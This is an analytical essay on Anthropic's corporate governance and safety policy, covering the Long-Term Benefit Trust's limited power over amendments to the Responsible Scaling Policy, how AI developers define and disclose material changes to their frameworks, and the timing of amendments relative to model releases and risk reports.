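The board had seven seats in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Process of elimination indicates that it had also elected Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Its fourth seat was vacant. Common stockholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi.

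Anthropic's stock market listing in November changed who controls the other three seats. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
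| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

The Class F share decides the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. The Trust and the founders can therefore fill the whole board between them, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. In 2023 Anthropic gave its later investors their own seat so that the board would hear their views. Investors can now win a seat only with the founders' support or if the founders disagree among themselves.

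The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The Class F share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust could outlast the founders' control.

Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it can opt out of the exchange's requirement that most directors be independent. If it does, the Trust's choice of directors will be the main safeguard against insiders and their allies dominating the board that votes on the RSP.

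### What a Trust-selected majority can block

According to Popular AI, the trustees have no authority under the S-1 to manage day-to-day operations or set strategy. A safety framework could easily count as strategy. Trustees who want to stop an amendment must therefore persuade directors to vote against it.

Those directors owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the Trust. Through its Class T share, the Trust can elect and remove them but can't tell them how to vote. A director whom the Trust selected for general good judgment might conclude that the trustees are wrong about a particular amendment.

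Even if all the Trust's directors side with the Trust, the outcome of a board vote can depend on whether a seat is empty. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The table below shows what would happen if every director attended and the three directors from outside the Trust's group supported an amendment.

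| Trust-elected directors in office | All of them oppose the amendment | One of them supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes, 4 to 3 |
| Three | Tied 3 to 3; the chief executive can pass it | Passes, 4 to 2 |

When the board is full, the Trust's directors can block an amendment only if they all vote together. If one of their seats is empty, they also need another director's vote, because one of the two people who proposed the amendment breaks ties. Jay Kreps resigned from one of these seats in May, so the Trust's "majority" was at most half the board for about five months, and loops urged the Trust to fill the vacancy. The listing may have changed the tie-breaking rule, since loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again at that point.

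### Powers that the board could take back

The Trust has more direct power over particular decisions under the RSP than over the RSP itself. Version 3.2, from April 2026, let the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and formally required Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. Anthropic must now carry out a review if the Trust requests one, though the review can be private and cover only part of a report. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has also needed the Trust's approval of the reviewers it chooses, but has only had to consult the board. These roles are reversed when Anthropic amends the RSP.

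The Trust can also trigger a review indirectly. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if the Trust, the RSO, the chief executive or the board judges that the public version omits information an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic must then complete a full external review if the report covers a model that has passed its threshold for automated AI research. To redact awkward findings without triggering that review, the company would need all four to go along with it.

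The strongest of these powers is the Trust's veto over a Risk Report in which the danger from competitors' models plays a major role. Suppose Anthropic admits that a new model is dangerous but wants to proceed because its rivals' models are no safer. If the board approves the report but the trustees refuse, Anthropic can't go ahead on that basis under version 3.4.

However, the chief executive and the RSO could then propose deleting the requirement for the Trust's approval. Anthropic would consult the trustees, who would presumably object, and the board could adopt the amendment and publish it on the same day. The report would then need only the board's approval, which it already has.

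This is a serious weakness, because the Trust's veto matters only after the board has approved an amendment, and by then the board has a reason to remove the veto. The Trust is protected mostly by the embarrassment that removal would cause, since employees and journalists would almost certainly notice if the veto disappeared soon after the Trust had used it. That might well be enough to deter a company that sells itself on safety, but every other promise in the RSP has the same protection.

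The Trust's right to elect directors is much harder to remove than its specific powers over safety, because Anthropic put that right in the charter, which the board can't change alone, and the safety powers in a document that it can. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. The charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of some major events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares.

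### If the trustees object and the board goes ahead

Suppose the chief executive and the RSO send the trustees a draft on Monday that weakens a promise about testing. The trustees object on Tuesday. On Wednesday the board approves the draft anyway, and Anthropic publishes it with immediate effect. Anthropic has still followed the amendment clause, because it consulted the Trust.

The quickest way for trustees to respond to an amendment they oppose would be to tell the public. But the RSP doesn't give them a place to publish an objection, and it doesn't require Anthropic to mention one in the changelog. A resignation would attract attention, but it would also leave one fewer critic on the Trust.

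The trustees could also ask for an external review of the company's Risk Report. Anthropic normally gives reviewers about 30 days to comment and promises not to restrict what they publish, except to protect confidential information. Public criticism could therefore appear in five or six weeks. The review would cover the report, not the amendment, but a reviewer could point out that weaker testing had made the company's claims less convincing. If the amendment had also deleted the Trust's right to request reviews, the trustees would have to rely on Anthropic's goodwill to get one.

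The Trust's most powerful option is to replace directors. As the only holder of Class T stock, it can probably remove a director within a day by written consent. Finding a good replacement takes longer, and one seat stood empty from May to October. If the Trust removed a director before a successor was ready, it would weaken its own side in the next vote.

The trustees could go further and remove all their directors at once. Under Delaware's default rule, the remaining three would be too few for a valid meeting of a seven-member board. This would stop any further amendments and nearly everything else the board does, so responsible trustees would probably try it only in an emergency.

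New directors couldn't restore the old text on their own either, because the chief executive and the RSO would still have to propose it. The whole process could easily take months. If Anthropic had weakened its testing rules to release a model that week, the model would have been in use long before the old rules were restored.

Stockholders might also overrule the trustees. Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 with what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would grow as the Trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting, but that over time there would be less need for corrections and more at stake. Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that treated this power to terminate the Trust as the key difference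 between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's, but still described Anthropic's as the better model.

That paper predates the listing. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would presumably do so through their Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. In a dispute over the RSP, the chief executive could then act for the same side in several roles. He helps propose the amendment, votes on it as a director, may break a tie, and belongs to the group of founders whose support an override needs.

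But he would need most of the founders to agree on how to use their share, and the employees to back them. An employee vote on whether to overrule the Trust about safety would be slow and very hard to keep quiet. Many of the voters would also know a lot about the dispute, since at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports. An employee vote seems a better safeguard than a vote of outside investors, though employees who own stock have money at stake too.

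### The February 2026 rewrite

The Trust's biggest test so far was version 3.0 of the policy, which ended Anthropic's promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever competitors did. The amendment clause then in force required the company to consult the Trust and then get the board's approval. The policy's changelog doesn't record what the trustees advised.

According to Popular AI, Narasimhan joined the board only in April 2026. Unless someone else held his seat before him, the Trust had chosen at most three of the directors in office that February. The founders and investors had chosen the other three. The largest amendment in the RSP's history therefore probably passed before the Trust had selected a majority of the board.

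The content of the amendment should have interested the trustees. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had incentives to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against nation-states, rather than put a fast release above everything else. Version 3.0 moved that level of security, along with other safeguards, to the industry-wide recommendations.

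This doesn't show that the Trust failed. The trustees may have accepted Anthropic's argument that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. They may also have objected and lost, or asked for something in return. The Trust's veto over reports that rely on comparisons with competitors was probably added in version 3.0, since no later changelog entry mentions adding it. If so, that version let Anthropic give more weight to its competitors' behaviour but also gave the Trust a say in when it could do so. The Trust gained its powers over external review nine weeks later. Those powers could be a concession to worried trustees or an improvement that Anthropic had planned anyway.

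### The dispute over how much the Trust matters

Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. Shortly before the S-1 appeared, a Wall Street Journal article republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the Trust as opaque and noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms governing it. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might constrain how the Trust appoints directors. Without the trust agreement, outsiders couldn't tell what supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. The Trust would be fairly secure if the threshold were 90%, but dependent on a few large stockholders if it were 60%.

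Critics also worry about who can sue the trustees. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to enforce it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the Trust's legal designers, explains that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. But these enforcers are more likely to complain that the trustees are costing the company money than that the trustees are too timid about safety. Members of the public can't sue the trustees for quietly accepting a weaker RSP.

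The best-supported criticism of the Trust is that it is slow to make appointments. In 2024 critics were already complaining that it hadn't replaced two trustees who had left or filled a board seat it was entitled to fill. The board vacancy in 2026 suggests that the problem persisted. Appointing directors is the Trust's main power, and using it takes only time and effort. Caution partly excuses the delay, since a bad director could do more damage than a vacancy. But the Trust needs all four of its directors to block an amendment, so it shouldn't leave a seat empty for months.

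Defenders reply that critics focus too much on the word "consultation". A board with a Trust-selected majority approves every amendment, so the trustees' views should influence its decisions long before anyone threatens to remove a director. Anthropic says the Trust's job includes advising the board and the company's leadership, and trustees reportedly often attend board meetings. The regular briefings on Risk Reports should also help them understand what an amendment would change in practice. On this view, management would rarely propose an amendment that the trustees strongly opposed, and a veto would add little.

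This is a good argument when the board is full and the trustees are well informed. It also fits how most boards work, with members settling disagreements before the vote. But Bilanz goes too far when it says without qualification that the Trust can block important decisions, since the trustees can't themselves block an amendment to the RSP.

Defenders can also point out that the Trust and the board have had no known conflict over the RSP. That could mean that the two bodies agree, that the trustees win their arguments in private, or that the trustees seldom argue. Anthropic's changelog does not resolve the question, because none of its entries for the nine versions since 2023 mentions what the Trust advised.

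## What counts as a material change

A material change is one important enough to trigger extra duties, such as showing it to directors or publishing the reasons for it. OpenAI, for example, promises to show directors an update to its Frontier Governance Framework and publish its reasons only if the update is material. The person who decides whether an edit is material normally works for the developer, and if they decide it is minor, hardly anyone else needs to look at it.

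The word "material" has less effect at Anthropic, because the board must approve every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, including those Anthropic calls "minor". But directors, employees and journalists have limited time and will probably read an update less carefully if it is labeled minor.

### Definitions from securities and consumer law

The best-known definition comes from US securities law. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had to tell its stockholders before a vote, the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable stockholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a stockholder *might* consider important, partly because it would lead companies to bury stockholders in trivial information.

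The Court extended this definition to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The Court said that when an event may never happen, materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. This test suits safety frameworks, which mostly deal with unlikely disasters. A rule about models that help build biological weapons can be material even if the company never has to use it.

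In consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception treats a claim as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or use of a product. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, so a company can't easily argue that a promise in its advertising didn't matter to consumers.

Both definitions depend on how a particular audience would react, and neither audience is quite right for a safety framework. An investor might care about the theft of a model mainly because of what it would cost the company. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails probably wouldn't switch because of its developer's defences against dishonest staff. The people a stolen model could harm may not be investors or customers.

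### A definition based on the promise itself

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI developers revise their frameworks, instead defines materiality by what happens to each commitment. A change is material if it alters at least one of six features. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "if outside experts find that a model can help build a biological weapon, we will delay its release and publish their findings". A developer could change each feature as follows:

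- **Scope:** "a model" becomes "a model we sell to the public".
- **Threshold or trigger:** "can help" becomes "can greatly help".
- **Actor:** "outside experts" becomes "our staff".
- **Strength of the obligation:** "will" becomes "aim to".
- **Disclosure:** "publish their findings" becomes "give their findings to the board".
- **Consequence:** "delay its release" becomes "add filters".

Rewording a commitment without changing its strength, reorganising the text and fixing typos don't count as material changes. This definition is easier to apply than the legal ones because nobody has to guess what an investor or customer would think. Its weakness is that it treats large and small changes alike, so moving a deadline from 30 days to 31 is as material as deleting a promise to pause development.

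### What SB 53, the EU Code and OpenAI leave undefined

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu notes that the law doesn't define the term. The developer must therefore first decide for itself whether a change is material, although a regulator could later disagree. Since a breach can bring a penalty, a cautious lawyer might advise publishing a justification even in doubtful cases.

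The EU Code of Practice mostly avoids the problem. A developer that follows the Code must include a changelog with every update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. But the Code doesn't specify how detailed the changelog must be. A developer could arguably explain how its framework changed by writing "we refined our thresholds", without saying which threshold moved or in which direction.

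OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the phrase "material updates" but doesn't define it or specify who decides which updates qualify. Presumably the legal department, which runs the update process, decides. OpenAI does give examples of when a report on an individual model might need updating, such as when further training materially changes the model's capabilities. It could have given similar examples for the framework.

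For EU purposes, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of a fuller document. OpenAI could therefore change the fuller document and send the update to the AI Office without changing anything the public can read.

### Version 2.2: employees who might steal a model

Anthropic's amendments are good test cases because the company has published the old and new texts and its own description of each change. In May 2025, days before it first applied its ASL-3 Security Standard to a model, Anthropic made what it called "a minor revision" to a footnote. The standard sets out which attackers the company must be well protected against if they try to steal a model's weights.

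In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

The new definition classes insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the sales department who has neither is therefore a basic insider.

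Suppose an engineer with permanent access plans to copy the weights and sell them to a criminal gang. Under version 2.1, the exclusion didn't cover this engineer, so Anthropic had to consider the threat when it argued that its security was good enough. Under version 2.2, it could leave the threat out. The main text still listed organised cybercrime groups and "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covered, so a reader who skipped the footnote wouldn't have known that Anthropic was promising less.

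In its changelog, Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a model for weapons by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees would be able to steal one. It also argued that the dangers from automated AI research generally didn't depend on stolen weights. These arguments may justify the change, but they don't make it minor. Anthropic could also point out that the phrase "most insider risk" had always allowed some exceptions, but the policy didn't specify how many employees could request access, so outsiders couldn't tell how much protection the company had removed.

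Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had also described the changes in version 2.1 as "minor updates". That version added a capability threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models that needed the level below it. The policy's changelog mentions the dropped promise, but Anthropic's public update page mentions only the more general promise that replaced it.

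### Version 3.1: a different measure of progress

On its update page, Anthropic described version 3.1, from April 2026, as "two minor updates". It was more careful in the policy's changelog, where it called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but admitted that the new definition of its threshold for automated AI research involved "some substantive changes".

One of the two updates really was minor, because its new sentence about Anthropic's freedom to pause development neither added nor removed any duties for the company.

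The other update settled whether "doubling" referred to progress or to researchers' productivity, but it also replaced a fixed historical baseline with one that Anthropic estimates. Under version 3.0, the threshold involved compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions".

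This change could make the threshold easier or harder to reach. If bigger budgets would have sped up progress anyway, the new baseline is higher and a model has to do more to double it. If progress would otherwise have slowed, the new baseline is lower.

Zhu compared all of version 3.1 of Anthropic's safety framework with version 3.0 and found five material changes among 61 commitments. Four changes weakened a commitment and one added a new commitment. Anthropic marked all five in its redline, but its written summaries omitted a change in how it decides whether an internal model belongs in a Risk Report. In the summaries, Anthropic mentioned a change in how it uses staff feedback on those reports, but not whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment.

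### Version 3.4: steady progress no longer counts

By July 2026, people had asked Anthropic whether it would consider its threshold crossed if AI progress stayed constant or slowed, but would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic answered that it would not, and rewrote the threshold to match.

Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI's help and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic also used to ask whether continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", and now asks whether it "seems likely to". Anthropic explains the first change in its changelog but doesn't mention the second there.

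The table applies the three definitions to hypothetical years in which AI caused the speed-up and the other conditions hold. One unit is the average yearly progress from 2018 to 2024.

| Invented year | Expected without AI's help | Fastest past rate without AI's help | Actual progress | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big budgets, some help from AI | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
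| Steady progress that depends on AI | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Very rapid progress | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

Both amendments can therefore change the result. The July amendment can only make this part of the threshold harder to reach, because it adds a condition and tightens another. (Anthropic left the other way of crossing the threshold, through a model that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, unchanged.)

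Anthropic's reasoning is sensible but incomplete. It wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. However, a company that would make less than half as much progress without its models relies on them heavily, and this reliance is also a reason to check them closely. The RSP has a separate threshold for sabotage by models that people rely on, but crossing it doesn't trigger all the same duties.

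The RSP calls a model "highly capable" once it crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's duty to get a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report depends on that label, and so does its promise to delay development when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The July amendment narrowed both commitments without changing the passages that state them.

Version 3.4 also let Anthropic base a Risk Report on the models it had at a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released on 10 June could therefore be missing from a report published on 30 June, and the next report might not appear for six months. Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, so the change mainly affects more modest releases. The change is small but material, because it reduces what Anthropic must report in a case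 that could easily happen.

To its credit, Anthropic listed five changes in version 3.4 of its safety framework, gave reasons for most of them, and called only typo and formatting corrections minor.

### How many changes go unannounced

Zhu measured how often developers' own descriptions leave out material changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that covered the same subject, then recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu also looked for new commitments.

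The next step was to check whether someone who read only the developer's changelog, redline or announcement would learn of each change and its direction. Many descriptions gave only part of this information. For example, Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" when it reduced discussions of its framework from every six months to at least every twelve months. A reader would know that the schedule had changed but not that the discussions could become rarer.

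Eight pairs came with a description that the study could score, and together they contained 392 material changes. Developers did not mention 30% of these changes at all, and the figure rises to 64% if partial descriptions like Microsoft's count as failures. xAI published no description of any of its four revisions, so neither figure includes them.

Zhu found 86 material changes in Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as version 3.0. The company's long announcement didn't mention 27 of them, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog for its 2025 Preparedness Framework omits a new footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards.

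Leaving aside new commitments, three-quarters of the material changes weakened, removed or relocated a promise. Developers failed to describe 70% of these fully, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a promise. The shares they did not describe even partially were much closer, at 33% and 30%. Developers seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be vaguer about the ones that loosen their rules.

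The study's main weakness is that only Zhu, its author, and several Claude models coded the changes. One model did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. The model then repeated the work three times, and fresh copies of it recoded 249 disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study, though its two scored revisions did about as badly as the rest.

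The coders agreed closely on which changes were material. The two other Claude models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against the study's final codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced a change fully, partly or not at all, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The share of changes that developers didn't mention at all also fell from 53% to 30% during rechecking, while the broader figure moved only from 67% to 64%. The 30% figure is therefore less reliable than the broader one.

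The results also depend on how finely one divides a framework. If each section counts as one unit, and a changelog covers it by mentioning any change in it, the figures fall to 49% and 20%, but someone who relied on the changelogs would still miss a lot.

### A test based on what the company must do

A workable test is whether the company would have to treat any plausible model, employee or incident differently under the new text. If so, the change is material, whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. By this test, the insider footnote, both rewrites of the automated-research threshold and the 30-day rule for Risk Reports are material, but the sentence about Anthropic's freedom to pause is not.

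This test gives similar results to Zhu's definition, but it is easier to argue about than whether a change is "significant". Anyone who thinks a change is material has to describe a case, such as the engineer who sells the weights, and the company can then explain what it would do.

The test for a material change should compare what the old and new texts require, not what the company currently does. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports, which it said it had already done in the previous report. The promise didn't change its practice at the time, but Anthropic could no longer stop disclosing redactions without breaking the policy or amending it.

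The test works badly for a long series of small edits. Applied strictly, it would count a one-day change to a deadline as material, so a company would reasonably want an exception for trivial changes. But the company could then loosen a rule in many steps, each small enough to fall under the exception. One remedy is to compare the new text with the version from a year or two earlier as well as with the version it replaces.

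A longer comparison shows that Anthropic's automated-research threshold became much harder for outsiders to check. In version 2.1, Anthropic estimated normal progress at 35-fold a year, measured in effective computing power, and set its higher research threshold at roughly 1,000-fold, or about 35 times 35. Outsiders could at least try to check progress against that number. By version 3.4, the threshold depended partly on Anthropic's estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help.

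A reviewer who compares only the sentences that contain promises can easily miss changed definitions. Anthropic narrowed its promise about "internal employees" through a footnote and its promise to delay development through the definition of "highly capable". A reviewer therefore has to read each promise twice, first with the old definitions and then with the new ones.

Removing an example can be a material change. Google DeepMind described a threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Under Zhu's rules, removing an illustrative example isn't normally material, but the study rightly counted this change because almost nobody could tell what "substantially" meant without the number and the dates.

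The test can also miss relocated text. A promise moved word for word into an internal guide still covers every model as before, even if management can now delete it without a board vote. A change in who can amend a promise should therefore count as material even if the promise stays the same. This matters because developers did not fully describe six of the eight relocations in Zhu's study.

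## Notice periods and amendments made just before a model release

Even a complete and accurate changelog is of limited use if it appears after the model goes on sale. Developers choose when to publish an amendment as well as how to describe it, and their own notice rules hardly limit the timing.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to publish a new text before any changes "take effect". In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it promises to publish the text "prior to or on" the effective date. Neither version sets a minimum number of days. The newer wording mostly matches what Anthropic was already doing, since the company dated its update-page entries for all seven amendments from version 2.0 to version 3.3 to the day each took effect. Under the old wording, though, an employee could have argued that publishing on the day a change took effect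 was too late.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of the update, so the explanation can come after a model release. If OpenAI loosened a risk tier on 1 June and released a model under the new tier on 2 June, it could wait until 1 July to publish the explanation, when customers had been using the model for four weeks. The amendment clauses in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's framework don't mention public notice.

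None of these rules guarantees outsiders a period in which to object or requires the company to answer their objections. Even without a right to object, a few weeks' notice would let employees and journalists ask which model the company had in mind while it could still change its plans.

### Three amendments and what followed them

The table shows three amendments, each made shortly before an event to which the new text applied. In the 2026 case, that event was a Risk Report.

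| Amendment | What followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | Release of o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 1 day |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 days |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Date up to which the August Risk Report covers Anthropic's models, 15 July 2026 | 7 days |
| | Publication of that report, 14 August 2026 | 37 days |
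| | Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, 10 November 2026 | 125 days |

A short gap looks bad, but it doesn't show that a company rewrote a rule to get a model past it. Four questions help to judge each case:

- Would the old text have bound this model?
- Did the amendment loosen or tighten the rules for it?
- Did the company give a reason that would hold even if it had nothing to release?
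- Would waiting until after the release have made anyone less safe?

Whether an amendment tightens or loosens the rules matters because the strongest reason for giving no notice is urgency. A company that has just discovered a dangerous ability in its model should tighten its rules the same day. It is much harder to think of a case in which safety requires a company to loosen a rule that quickly.

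### Version 2.2 and Claude Opus 4

Eight days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 Security Standard to a model, Claude Opus 4, it removed the more capable employees from the list of potential thieves that the standard had to stop. The earlier version of the standard would almost certainly have applied to Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic to treating a model as having passed a threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below it, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass harm.

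The public doesn't know whether Anthropic could have met the old standard in time. If it could have, the amendment made no practical difference to Opus 4, and there was no reason to hurry. Otherwise, the amendment spared the company a delay or an embarrassing admission.

Anthropic also had an alternative to amending the policy. Under the same policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company couldn't put in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. Anthropic might have left its promise about insiders in place, disclosed which part it had not yet met, and relied on that provision.

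Anthropic's stated reason for the change, that theft by employees adds little to the danger, doesn't depend on Opus 4. But it was just as true on 31 March, when Anthropic published version 2.1 without changing the footnote about insiders. Anthropic changed the footnote in the next six weeks, most likely because it was applying the standard to a real model.

Waiting would probably have delayed Anthropic and cost it money without reducing safety. The best counterargument is that work on insider controls would have taken security staff away from defences that Anthropic considered more important, but this is less convincing because Anthropic did not make the argument itself.

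### OpenAI's revised framework and o3

When OpenAI announced its revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it listed six earlier systems whose safety findings it had published. It didn't mention o3 and o4-mini, the two reasoning models it released the next day.

The old framework probably wouldn't have blocked o3 or o4-mini. It barred the release of models above medium risk, and OpenAI judged that neither model reached High in the three categories it still tracked. However, the old framework also required a rating for persuasion, and the new one didn't. OpenAI had rated earlier reasoning models medium for persuasion, the highest rating that still allowed release.

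OpenAI also tightened some rules in the revision. It introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe the protections for a dangerous model and how the company checked that they work. These reports matter mainly for models that reach High, so they did little to constrain o3.

The reasons OpenAI gave did not depend on the timing of a release. It now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It also said it needed automated tests that could keep up because it could improve reasoning models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The second reason concerns models like o3, but it describes a lasting change in how OpenAI develops its models.

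A complete revision takes a long time to write, so OpenAI is unlikely to have drafted this one in response to o3's final test results, but it could have chosen the publication date with o3 in mind. The motive could have been innocent, because readers should know which rules a company applied to a new model. If OpenAI had tested o3 under the new framework and published that framework a month after the release, outsiders would have judged the release against a text the company had stopped using. However, publishing the framework a month before the release would have met this need equally well, and nothing in the announcement suggests that a month's wait between the two would have endangered anyone.

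### Version 3.4 and the August Risk Report

Anthropic's July 2026 amendment changed two rules that mattered for its next Risk Report, one of which now lets the company set the report's cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic chose 15 July as the cut-off for its *Risk Report* (2026). It published the report on 14 August, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) shows, and so used the full 30 days the new rule allows.

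The old text would therefore have required a more up-to-date report. Anthropic explained that it wanted to avoid adding very recent developments at short notice, a lesson its staff seem to have learned from writing such reports (this one is 186 pages long). Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month is now "quite a while" in AI development.

The other change, to the threshold for automated AI research, mattered more. In the public report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than the factor of two that the threshold requires. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

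METR, which read both versions, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low on 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

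The result was close enough that the July amendment, which added the comparison with the fastest past rate, could have changed the outcome. Suppose the ratio under that comparison is 1.97. If progress without AI would have been 2% slower than the fastest past rate, the ratio under the old test would have been 2.01, enough for a doubling.

Zinner notes that Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". If so, progress would presumably have slowed without them, and in that case the old test is easier to meet than the new one. The public evidence doesn't show which baseline produced the 1.97 figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the old test would have given a different answer.

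The August report would have needed a full outside review if it was heavily redacted and Anthropic had concluded that a model in it crossed the threshold. A full review would have covered every section, but METR reviewed only the one on automated research, and its review came out 12 weeks after the report. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review.

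Anthropic's reason for the new threshold was that it should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that reason would apply whether or not a report was coming. Keeping the old threshold until September would have posed no obvious danger, since the most likely result was an extra review. Anthropic did at least list both changes in the report's introduction, so readers could see that the rules had changed since the previous report.

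### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic announced in documents for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of its stock market filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November, it had determined that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

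Others had reached a similar view slightly earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

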